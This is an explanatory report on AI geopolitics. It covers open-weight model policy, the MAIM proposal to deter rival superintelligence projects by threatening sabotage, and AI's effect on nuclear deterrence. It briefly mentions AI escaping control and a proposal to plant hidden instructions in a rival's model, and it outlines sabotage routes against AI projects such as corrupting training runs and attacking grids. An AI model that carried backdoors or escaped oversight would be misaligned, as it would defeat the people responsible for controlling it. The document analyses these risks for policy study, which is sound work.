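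The two approaches are more compatible than the title of Toner's essay implies. Security and chip controls lengthen the buffer, which gives more time for repairs, and the controls are worth less if nobody uses that time. But the two approaches compete for money and political attention. For hacking, where the buffer is short and repairs are possible, the events of 2026 favor putting most of both into defense. The case for holding back weights is stronger in biology, because defenses are slow to build and one failure could do enormous harm.

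### The case for open weights

People who want weights published generally don't deny these risks, but argue that the benefits are larger and more certain. An open-weight model can run on a hospital's own computers, so patients' data never leaves the building. Its users can adapt it, and no supplier can withdraw it or raise the price. Mozilla describes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a plant-disease checker that works on East African farmers' phones without a signal. In September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model and cost 60% as much. Some safety research, including part of AISI's, also requires access to weights.

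Supporters of open models also argue that if only a few companies and two governments control the strongest models, everybody else needs their permission to use them. Open models give smaller countries and companies an alternative, and give defenders who can't get into a program like Anthropic's something to work with. Critics reply that attackers get the same model on the same day, and that nobody can take it back if releasing it turns out to be a mistake. Supporters answer that a release should be judged by how much risk it adds to what attackers could already do with older open models or stolen access to closed ones. According to the NCSC, the added risk for hacking has been modest so far. It could grow with each release, so a favorable assessment of one model may not hold for the next.

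Chinese companies have commercial reasons for publishing their models' weights. Many foreign customers won't send data to servers in China but will run a Chinese model on their own servers. The chip shortage also makes it hard for a Chinese developer to serve the whole world, and with open weights other companies supply the chips. A company that is behind loses less by giving its model away than the leader would, and doing so puts pressure on the leader's prices. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng also said in 2024 that closed models protect a company only for a while and that openness attracts talented engineers.

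These reasons may not last. A developer that catches up has more to lose by giving away its best models, and training costs keep rising. Alibaba already kept its largest model of 2025, Qwen3-Max, closed. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term future of open models as a question of economics more than ability. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their models, the gap between open and closed models would widen quickly, even without a new treaty or export rule.

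Washington is interested in open models because China's have succeeded. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages American companies to publish open models, partly because the models that people build on could become the global standard. Officials would prefer that foreign businesses and universities not depend on models that Beijing can influence. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. A ban would have restricted American developers while leaving the Chinese models Kimi and GLM available everywhere else, including to criminals.

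Promoting open models conflicts with slowing China down. A Chinese company can download an American open model and train it further, without needing fraudulent accounts. How much this matters depends on how good the model is. Amazon's Ergo, published on December 1, trails Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months, so it gives Chinese developers, and attackers, little that they did not already have. An American open model that overtook the Chinese ones would win more users abroad, but it would also give Chinese companies a model they could not yet make themselves.

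## Deterring a rival's AI project by threatening sabotage

### How nuclear deterrence works

Nuclear weapons deter a nuclear attack only if enough of them would survive it for the country to retaliate. This ability to retaliate is called a second strike. In the 1950s many people thought that two nuclear powers deterred each other automatically, a view Wohlstetter (1958) disputed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror*. The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that ten old bombers with ten hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter answered that even a bomber in a very strong shelter would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving the attack aimed at it.

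Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It has to be safe and affordable in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the air defenses and destroy its targets even if people have taken shelter. If a country has 100 missiles, half of them survive the attack, and 80% of the remaining missiles clear each of the last four hurdles, about 20 destroy their targets. If only five survive, about two destroy their targets, and a reckless enemy might accept that. Submarines that are very hard to find have since made survival much easier to guarantee.

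The enemy also has to know about the surviving force. In his 1961 budget message, President Kennedy spoke of "making clear to any potential aggressor" that enough weapons would survive. The U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quoted the message as an authoritative statement of American policy.

The limit must also be clear. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the main nuclear powers tolerate each other's arsenals but would respond to a launch at once. Finally, the threat must be believable. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) divides this into capability, the technical means to carry out the threat, and will, the resolve to do so despite the consequences. Will is the difficult part of nuclear deterrence, because retaliation would not bring back a destroyed country.

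### Punishment and denial

Schaub (2009) explains that a threat deters only if defying it has a lower expected value than complying. A government can achieve this by punishment, which makes the consequences of the act worse, or by denial, which makes the act likely to fail. If Russia were considering seizing Estonia, threatening sanctions would be deterrence by punishment, and deploying enough troops to stop the invasion would be deterrence by denial. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on punishment because no defense can reliably stop a large missile attack.

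*What Deters and Why* (2018), a RAND study of how to prevent wars, reports that some theorists consider denial more persuasive than punishment. An attacker can see the troops in its way, but has to guess whether its victim would carry out a punishment. But Wirtz (2018), in *How Does Nuclear Deterrence Differ from Conventional Deterrence?*, calls threats of denial with conventional weapons "contestable", because the results of conventional battles are hard to predict and the target may doubt that the threat would succeed.

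### The argument for MAIM

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which deters mainly by denial, because rivals would sabotage a project before it succeeded.

The argument starts from the premise that a rival's superintelligence is dangerous whether or not the rival controls it. A country that kept control could use it to invent new weapons, including missile defenses good enough to nullify every other country's nuclear deterrent. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would reassure Russia, for instance. If a country lost control of its superintelligence, its rivals and allies would both be in danger. Other governments therefore have reason to want the project stopped whichever outcome they think is more likely.

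A second premise is that such projects are easy to see and damage. They need billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Hendrycks and his co-authors estimate that building one underground would take three to five times as long. Hendrycks and Khoja add that security at most AI companies is lax, and that a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

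Rival states must also be able and willing to disrupt the work. Intelligence agencies and military cyber commands already spy on rivals' technology and prepare attacks on their networks. Barnett and Scher list three precedents: Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear program, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's.

If all this is true, a bid for dominance would provoke rivals to disrupt it, and a government that understands this may decide not to make one. According to Wildeford and Delaney, if the United States is ahead, this reasoning assumes that China prefers the risk of war to American domination and that the United States prefers slower AI development to a war with China.

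An earlier proposal also relied on the threat of force. In a 2023 *TIME* article, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development, with member countries willing to bomb a data center that violated it. Under MAIM, states would make such threats out of self-interest, without a treaty.

The paper presents MAIM both as a description of how states will behave and as advice. Hendrycks and Khoja separate the two more clearly. They expect that rivals will, by default, attack threatening projects in an unplanned and dangerous way. Their advice is meant to make that behavior more predictable for some years, until governments can agree on verifiable arrangements.

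### From spying to strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalation that begins with espionage to find out what a rival is building. Covert sabotage comes next, such as interfering with training to make the model worse. If that isn't enough, a state could move to open cyberattacks on a data center or its supporting systems, and then to physical strikes on the data center itself. Hendrycks and colleagues treat physical strikes as a last resort and think they would probably be unnecessary. Broader hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI, are at the top of the ladder.

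MIRI notes that an escalation ladder gives the target a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether a milder measure has worked before trying a harsher one. Most of the steps are deterrence by denial, but threats against anything outside the AI project are deterrence by punishment. A comment posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article adds theft to the ladder, since a state that steals a rival's model weights narrows the gap without damaging anything.

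Hendrycks and his colleagues suggest several ways to keep this standoff from turning into a war:

- **Agree on what each step means.** Each government should know that the other is prepared to sabotage a threatening project, so that it doesn't mistake a cyberattack on a data center for the start of a general war.
- **Say which projects would provoke an attack.** The main example is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's practice of using AI to help human researchers. Governments could add other limits through talks.
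- **Improve cyberattacks.** A state that can stop a project through its computers has less need of missiles.
- **Put large data centers far from cities.** The nuclear powers did the same with many of their missile silos, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* lists this among the requirements for stability.
- **Allow inspections.** Inspectors could help a rival tell a superintelligence project from a data center that runs chatbots. AI systems might eventually do some of the checking without revealing company secrets.
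- **Don't make projects impossible to sabotage.** A sudden effort to harden data centers could look like preparation for a bid for dominance.

The last suggestion has a Cold War parallel. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defenses, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to attack. But the suggestion is in tension with the paper's advice to protect model weights from terrorists and criminals, because a government could follow both only if its security kept out those groups but not a superpower's spies.

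### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Wildeford and Delaney identify seven features that make nuclear deterrence work and find none of them fully present in MAIM. The table covers most of these features and adds some other differences between nuclear deterrence and MAIM.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the state acts | After an attack | Before the project succeeds | No |
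| Main kind of threat | Punishment | Denial, with punishment at the top of the ladder | No |
| What must survive | Enough weapons to retaliate | The means to spy and sabotage | Partly |
| What stays exposed | Cities | Data centers | Partly |
| Clear limit | A nuclear launch | AI research that becomes automatic by degrees | No |
| Warning | Radar and satellites can detect missiles | Satellites see buildings, but not what the chips are doing | Partly |
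| Certainty of effect | A few warheads could destroy whole cities | Sabotage may fail, or only cause a delay | No |
| Knowing who attacked | Usually clear | Often unclear | No, but it matters less |
| Danger from the technology itself | Weapons do not launch themselves | An AI may escape control | No |

The difference in timing explains several of the others. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program before it produces a bomb. Such a policy doesn't require a second strike, because the saboteur acts first. The target also doesn't need to know who caused the damage, because its leaders have a reason not to start a project if they think somebody is likely to wreck it. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore reject criticisms that judge MAIM by the requirements of retaliation. Their argument answers the objections about second strikes and attribution, but denial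 still requires sabotage that works and a limit that both sides can recognize.

During the Cold War, nuclear powers protected their weapons but left their cities exposed to attack. MAIM relies on AI projects being exposed in the same way as the cities. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead follows the example of the protected weapons. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less.

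### How likely must failure be?

A simple example with invented numbers shows what a threat of sabotage has to achieve. State A gains 100 if its superintelligence project succeeds, loses 20 if a rival stops it, and gets 0 if it never tries. If *p* is the chance of being stopped, and the project otherwise succeeds, trying is worth:

100 × (1 − *p*) − 20 × *p* = 100 − 120*p*

This is negative only if *p* is above 100 ÷ 120, or about 83%. If A loses 100 instead of 20 when it is stopped, trying is worth 100 − 200*p*, and A should hold back if the chance of being stopped is above 50%.

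The value of holding back also matters. A might get 20 from it, for example through an agreement to share the benefits of safer AI. Or holding back might cost A 20, because the rival could then win. The chance of being stopped has to exceed these thresholds:

| Value to A of holding back | Being stopped costs 20 | Being stopped costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 40% |
| 0 | 83% | 50% |
| −20 | 100% | 60% |

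In the bottom left cell, the threat of sabotage cannot deter A, because being stopped is no worse for A than holding back. Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, object to MAIM for this reason, arguing that a state loses its program either way. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that defied the threat would also have to pay to protect its project and would face growing pressure from its rivals.

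A's rival can strengthen its threat by increasing what A would lose if its project were stopped. Destroying an expensive data center would add to that loss, but making the loss five times as large might require threatening things outside the AI project, which carries a greater risk of war. The rival can also make holding back more attractive. *What Deters and Why* stresses that a state compares aggression with its other options, so offers and reassurances can achieve some of what threats do. If MAIM worked in both directions, A would lose less by holding back, because it could stop its rival's project too.

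Saboteurs can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 30% chance of stopping the project for good, two attempts would raise the overall chance of success above the 50% threshold, and six would raise it above 83%. Real attempts are not independent, though, because the target repairs its weak points after each one.

### When is the threat worth carrying out?

A has no reason to hold back if it thinks its rival, B, would never attack. B should attack only if:

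chance that A's project would succeed × chance that the attack works × B's loss if A succeeds > cost of the attack

Suppose B would lose 100 if A's project succeeded, but B puts the chance of success at 50%, lower than A does. An attack with an 80% chance of stopping the project would then be worth 40 to B (0.5 × 0.8 × 100). That would justify a cyberattack from which B expects to lose 10, counting the likely retaliation, but not a missile strike with a 10% chance of starting a war in which B would lose 600, since the expected loss is 60. If B gave the project only a 10% chance of success, stopping it would be worth just 8, too little to justify even the cyberattack.

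The cyberattack may also be more dangerous than it looks. Wildeford and Delaney point out that in 2018 the US government said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. If B's cyberattack had a 6% chance of starting the same war, B's expected loss from attacking would rise from 10 to 46, and B would no longer attack.

If A would lose only 20 by being stopped, it would go ahead unless its chance of being stopped reached 83%. Even if A were certain that B would launch the cyberattack, which involves a smaller loss for B, that chance would be only 80%. A would therefore go ahead, and B would attack, because sabotage could still prevent the outcome B fears. If A would lose 100 by being stopped, it would hold back as long as it thought B was at least 63% likely to attack. Threats of sabotage are easier to believe than threats of nuclear retaliation, since a country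 that has already suffered a nuclear attack gains little by retaliating. But for the same reason, sabotage is more likely to follow when the threat fails.

The calculation changes if AI greatly improves computer security. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if frontier projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. If better security cut the cyberattack's chance of working to 15%, the attack would be worth only 7.5 to B, less than it costs. A missile strike would still have an 80% chance of working, but it would make sense only once B was more than 75% sure that A would succeed. B would therefore do nothing until late in the project, and would then have to choose between a missile strike and letting A finish.

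## Whether threats of sabotage would work

Nobody has shown publicly that one state has sabotaged another's frontier AI project. The evidence on MAIM therefore comes mostly from attacks on nuclear programs, the 2026 war with Iran and war games. It suggests that a rival could slow a project, at some risk, but could rarely be sure of stopping it.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that intelligence agencies may watch the wrong things. Agencies can photograph data centers and count chips, but satellite images don't show better algorithms. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations, as well as many American developers. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, the magazine that published this criticism.

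If software improves at the rate Epoch AI estimated, a company that adds no chips for a year can, by the end of it, do work that would have required 2.8 times as many chips at the start.

American analysts made a similar mistake about China's first nuclear bomb. Satellites had photographed a test tower in the desert at Lop Nur, but in August 1964 the analysts judged a test unlikely before the end of the year, partly because they thought China was short of plutonium. On October 16, China tested a bomb that used uranium instead.

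Arnold worries about false alarms as well as missed signals. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, for example, and mistake it for a superintelligence project. Suppose one large project in a hundred is a bid for dominance, and analysts flag 90% of those but also 5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 projects, they would flag 90 dangerous ones and 495 harmless ones, so only about 15% of the alarms would be real.

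A state might still act on such an alarm. In the earlier example, B would lose 100 if A's project succeeded. B could launch a cyberattack with an 80% chance of working, and would expect to lose 10 by doing so. If about 15% of alarms are real and every real bid would otherwise succeed, attacking after an alarm prevents an expected loss of 0.15 × 0.8 × 100 = 12. This is more than 10, so B should attack, although about 85% of its attacks would hit harmless projects.

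Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also expect AI to take months or years to get from fully automated research to superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. David Abecassis of MIRI thinks the transition could happen too fast for them to do so.

China may find it easier to see what American companies are doing than to judge what it means. Delaney notes in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of model can lead to superintelligence. China's leaders might therefore fail to react even if their spies reported everything accurately.

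Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to attack a project for crossing a line if it needs the inspections to know whether the project has crossed it. The state would have to threaten something else, which is closer to blackmail.

### Agreeing on where the line is

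Suppose AI systems do 60% of a laboratory's research this year, 75% next year and 90% the year after. None of these steps looks like the start of a bid for dominance, so a rival never has an obvious moment to act. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing".

Companies also improve models after training them, by giving them better tools or more practice, and can't fully predict the results. A model built to write better software will probably be better at AI research too. A ban on dangerous research abilities could therefore cover most frontier models.

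Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully automated AI research would clearly cross a line. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise limits. The United States has not said exactly which cyberattacks might bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They add that mild sabotage can make a limit clear if talks fail to do so.

The comparison with the grid is only partly reassuring, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while AI can take over research without any single event to mark the change. Vague limits also leave room for activity just below them. In 2024, American agencies reported that Chinese state hackers had gained access to power and water networks, apparently to prepare to disrupt them in a future crisis.

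Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, because outsiders can see both. But governments would then have to give up some of the benefits of ordinary AI. Several campuses already have close to a gigawatt of computers, so a strict limit on size would require closing or shrinking sites that companies use for everyday business.

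In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay from early 2026, RAND researcher Mazarr doubts that any decisive threshold exists. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields. Progress in biology, for instance, may be slow even with a very intelligent machine, and new weapons still have to be manufactured. If so, MAIM has no clear trigger, but also less need for one. A sudden intelligence explosion, which is the case that most worries Hendrycks and Khoja, would undermine this argument.

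### What earlier sabotage achieved

States have attacked rivals' nuclear programs several times, and have considered attacks that they did not carry out.

| Case | What happened | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 | The United States considered an attack and sounded out Moscow | None, though a State Department study had expected four or five years at best |
| China, 1969 | The Soviet Union asked how Washington would react to a strike | None |
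| Iraq, 1981 | Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor | Iraq never rebuilt it, but began a larger secret program |
| Syria, 2007 | Israeli aircraft destroyed a reactor that was nearly finished | Syria is not known to have built another |
| Iran, 2009–10 | The Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium | Estimates run from almost none to two years |
| Iran, June 2025 | Israel and the United States bombed enrichment sites | Early estimates ran from a few months to two years |

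Stuxnet made centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of the 9,000 machines at the Natanz plant. American officials claimed it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Skeptics point out that Iran replaced the broken machines within months and that its output of enriched uranium rose during 2010.

The attack on Osirak is harder to judge. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded that it turned a hesitant weapons effort into a determined one. By 1991 Iraq may have been within a few years of a bomb, and it took a war and intrusive inspections to end the program. International inspectors had been able to see the reactor but not what replaced it. A government that bombed an AI campus could similarly end up facing a project it could no longer see.

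Syria is the clearest success, but it had a single reactor, foreign help that was hard to replace and, from 2011, a civil war. Iran had thousands of trained people and several sites. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in February 2026, eight months after the 2025 strikes, citing its nuclear program among their reasons.

### How long could sabotage delay an AI project?

An AI project resembles Iran's program more than Syria's, because it has many skilled people and can move its work. Abecassis goes through the main ways of attacking one:

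- **Corrupting a training run.** Developers track a model's performance closely during training. Once they notice the damage, they can return to an earlier saved copy, so they lose only the work done since then.
- **Destroying chips by cyberattack.** The chips are in many places, under different operators and of different types. Staff who notice the attack can cut the power before it reaches most of them.
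- **Bombing data centers.** This also has to reach many sites, and everyone would know that an attack had taken place.

Bombing a data center would not destroy the model if copies of its weights existed elsewhere, because the developer could run them in another data center. If the New Carlisle site in Indiana were lost, for example, Colossus 2 would remain, with about 91% as much power for computers as New Carlisle had. Colossus 2 belongs to a different company, but the American government might be able to direct its use in an emergency.

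Abecassis has taken part in exercises in which players act as the American and Chinese governments during a race to superintelligence. The players often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed the projects but did not stop them. Abecassis acknowledges that the sample is small, and a game can only test what its designers thought of.

Delaney suggests that China could insert hidden instructions into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The Pentagon might then not trust the model with weapons or military planning, even if training finished on time. Checking billions of parameters for a hidden instruction is very hard, so a false claim could be almost as useful to China as a real instruction.

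The other reply is that a delay may be enough. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and Chinese sabotage stops its work for six months. China catches up, and the American project no longer offers a chance to dominate. Even a modest delay would be long compared with the few months that now separate the two countries' models. But if the United States retaliates and stops China's work for six months too, it regains its six-month lead. Sabotage also postpones, rather than removes, the danger that somebody builds a superintelligence and loses control of it.

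Delaney estimates a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence, a 60% chance that China would then use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying these gives about 25%, which Delaney presents as the chance of slowing AI by six months or more. But by Delaney's own definitions, the first two steps are enough to cause that delay, and their combined chance is 42%. The 25% is the chance that the United States also backs down. Although these estimates are guesses, the example illustrates how sabotage could delay American AI without persuading the United States to stop.

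### Data centers under fire

The war with Iran was the first real test of how well data centers withstand military attack. In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a nearby Amazon site in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting, and warned that recovery would take a long time. Banks and other businesses had outages.

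Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into groups of data centers, so that a fire or power failure in one group leaves the others running. The attacks badly impaired two of the three groups in the Emirates at once, which shows that backups that work well against independent accidents can fail when an enemy chooses the targets.

Cheap weapons can therefore disable a large commercial data center without destroying it. The attacks are weaker evidence about whether sabotage could stop an AI project, because these sites mainly served ordinary customers, and Amazon advised those customers to move their work to other regions. A developer in the middle of a large training run would have more trouble finding a spare site with enough chips.

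The Gulf is also much closer to Iran than Indiana is to China, but an attacker may not need long-range missiles. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and used 117 against air bases, including one more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine. This weakens Mazarr's claim that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. A comparable operation against a dozen large campuses seems possible, though a second one would be much harder once the target country was on guard.

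### Would a nuclear-armed state believe the threat?

None of the countries in the table that were attacked had nuclear weapons. China did not yet have them in 1964, and the United States still decided against striking it. By 1969 China had a small arsenal, and the Soviet Union did not attack either. Both governments had other reasons for restraint, including doubt that an attack would achieve much, but the record gives a nuclear-armed state little reason to expect an attacker to bomb its data centers.

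Threats of covert sabotage are easier to believe. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the United States had used cyber and electronic attacks against the missile program of North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons. One type of missile failed in most of its tests in 2016, though nobody outside the program knows how many of the failures the sabotage caused. North Korea turned to other designs and tested its first intercontinental missile in 2017.

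Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments treat training AI as a normal business activity and a missile attack on a data center as an outrage. For MAIM to work, governments would have to treat some AI projects as acts of aggression. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to happen as officials understand the danger. They note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they describe sabotage as self-defense against a state trying to gain total power.

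Rendall and colleagues also find it hard to imagine a war over apparently harmless computing, but they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think leaders would be more likely to take that kind of risk if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion. The threat of a physical attack may therefore become believable only at the last moment, when it is too late to discourage anyone from starting the project.

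A target might also disbelieve the threat and carry on. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that led to nothing, so Washington could ignore a serious one. Starting with small acts of sabotage and gradually doing more would show that Beijing meant it. Mazarr argues that a country that reached superintelligence before the attack came might be able to block it. A state that believed this would have a reason to speed up when threatened.

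### Would an attack stay limited?

A preventive attack is one meant to preserve the balance of power or to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three ways AGI could lead to such an attack. They judged the probability of war low in absolute terms. They also found that a state was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

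This is roughly the reverse of the usual MAIM scenario, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. One likely reason is that a country with the only AGI would already know what the AGI could do, whereas a country that attacked earlier would be risking war on a forecast.

The published RAND report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes its list of four factors that affect the risk of preventive attack: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if change is fast and the first country to reach it stays ahead.

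Clark takes this to mean that teaching leaders about the power of AI could make war more likely. MAIM has the same problem, because leaders who take superintelligence seriously enough to make believable threats are also most likely to carry them out.

Mazarr quotes an earlier critique in which he and fellow RAND researchers Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would study the other's AI work with near paranoia, and a false alarm could start a war. Arnold writes that if one side thinks the other suspects it of being close to superintelligence, it may expect an attack and strike first.

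Hendrycks and Khoja answer that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that come from superintelligence itself. They add that a rival that ignored the threats would reveal more about its intentions and would have to divert money from research to protecting its project.

That is a fair reply to those who assume rivals would otherwise leave each other alone, but it is less convincing as a defense of adopting MAIM as policy. A government that announces it will attack certain projects has to prepare the means, and its rival will see the preparations. Making sabotage more acceptable would also make it easier to justify against projects that are not dangerous. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on such threats, even though they expect slower AI development there. Their rating need not contradict Burdette and Demelash, who assessed AGI development in general.

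An attacker can't fully control how serious its attack looks. A data center that trains a frontier model may also run software for hospitals, banks or the armed forces. If sabotage disables it during a crisis over Taiwan, the Pentagon could interpret the attack as the start of an invasion.

Mazarr proposes instead that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that they prepare their societies for a long series of smaller AI dangers. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem. The promises would be weakest in the case MAIM is meant for, because a state that believed its survival was at stake would have little reason to keep its word.

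### Does protecting data centers make the balance steadier?

A developer can make an attack less useful by dividing its chips among several sites. Suppose each attack has an 80% chance of disabling its target, independent of the others. If a rival attacks all ten of a developer's equal-sized sites, the chance of disabling every one is 0.8^10, or about 11%, and on average two sites survive.

Data centers that survived sabotage could still train frontier models, since even a tenth of the Rubin chips in a 1 GW site could complete a recent frontier training run in less than 13 days. They would be less adequate for an intelligence explosion, which might require running huge numbers of AI researchers at once. If two of ten sites survived, they could run only a fifth as many as all ten.

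RAND's researchers generally favor this kind of protection. Clark quotes their recommendation of "dispersed, hardened, and redundant data centers", and Frelinger and Mueller build their strategy around resilience. States have less reason to attack in a crisis if they would gain little by it, and less reason to strike first if they expect to survive an attack. Mazarr compares this to the Cold War, when neither superpower could disarm the other.

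The comparison with submarines is flawed because an AI project that survives an attack keeps making progress towards the thing its rival fears. A surviving submarine preserves the ability to retaliate, and does nothing to its enemy if nobody attacks. Protecting an AI project could therefore reassure the country that owns it and alarm the other one.

Supporters of MAIM therefore want AI projects to remain vulnerable to sabotage. Delaney notes that an American government that wanted MAIM to work would avoid the highest level of computer security. But weaker security would also make it easier for China to steal the model weights, a risk that a government is unlikely to accept.

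The effect of protecting data centers probably depends on when and how companies do it. American companies already spread them over many places because power is scarce, and a rival has little reason to see that as a threat. A sudden move to bury one large project would seem more threatening, especially if the developer also stopped publishing and barred foreign visitors, and the rival might attack while it still could.

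Spreading out the chips also gives little protection if the sites depend on the same power line, substation or gas pipeline. A gigawatt campus may get its electricity through only a few large transformers. In 2013, gunmen shot at a substation near San Jose, California, and disabled 17 transformers. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, and repaired the damage in 27 days. If a transformer is beyond repair and no spare is available, a new one can take more than two years to arrive. Batteries and diesel generators could not easily run a training campus for anywhere near that long.

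The grid is an attractive target. Delaney lists secretly hiring local criminals to damage grid connections among the milder forms of sabotage open to China. Such an attack would be cheap and easy to deny, and might not hurt anyone. But the same lines often serve households and hospitals, so Washington might treat a larger attack as an attack on critical infrastructure. Generating power on site avoids relying on those lines, though a gas-fired campus still depends on its pipeline.

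The two countries also differ in what they could replace. An American company that lost a grid connection might have no other way to power its chips, while a Chinese company that lost its best chips would have plenty of electricity but might be unable to buy new ones.

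## AI, nuclear forces and the risk of war

The United States and China avoid attacking each other partly because each could retaliate with nuclear weapons after being struck first. If AI let one country destroy or block the other's nuclear weapons, the stronger side would have less reason for caution, and the weaker side would face a greater threat than any sabotage of its AI projects.

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that a country would need either a first strike that destroyed virtually all its rival's weapons or a nearly perfect defense against them. He expects countermeasures to defeat both.

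### Could AI find or block the weapons?

**Submarines.** Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies search mainly by sound, and modern missile submarines are very quiet. AI could pick out fainter signals by combining data from many sensors, but navies would still have to put those sensors in the ocean. A day after its last sighting, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 155,000 square kilometers. If each sensor can hear it from 10 kilometers away, covering that area takes about 500 sensors, and covering the area it could reach in ten days takes nearly 50,000.

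A navy that followed every submarine from port would avoid this search. The other side could then use decoys or move its submarines somewhere enemy ships can't go. Fearon mentions a suggestion to keep some in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai.

AI can search satellite images for trucks carrying missiles much faster than people can, but a truck may have moved by the time a weapon arrives. If the weapon takes 30 minutes, a truck traveling at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 1,260 square kilometers. If one warhead destroys every truck within 3 kilometers, covering that area takes about 45 warheads. A missile launched from nearby might arrive in 10 minutes, in which case five warheads would be enough. Tracking the truck continuously and using missiles that can change course in flight could reduce the number to one. Trucks are therefore probably easier targets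 than submarines, though they can hide in tunnels and travel among decoys.

The attacker also has to succeed almost everywhere at once. If it had a 99% chance of destroying each of 200 launchers, and each outcome were independent, it would have only a 13% chance of destroying them all. In practice the outcomes would not be independent, since one breakthrough in tracking could expose a whole fleet and one software fault could ruin the whole attack. Nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions, so Fearon doubts that even a very capable AI could calculate the odds for a leader.

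**Missile defense.** In space, a light decoy flies like a heavy warhead, so a defender may waste interceptors on decoys. AI might help the defender tell the two apart. Fearon counters that an attacker can use missiles that change direction unpredictably, or avoid the defenses altogether by smuggling bombs into the country. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile defense could stop.

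An imperfect first strike and an imperfect missile shield could together stop nearly all of China's warheads. China has more than 600, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). If a first strike destroyed 90% of them and a shield stopped 90% of the rest, about six would get through. The prospect of losing six cities should deter almost any president, but Chinese planners can't be comfortable with a margin that small. In May 2026 Russia and China complained that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, threatened strategic stability, according to The Standard's *Russia and China scold the United States over Golden Dome plans*.

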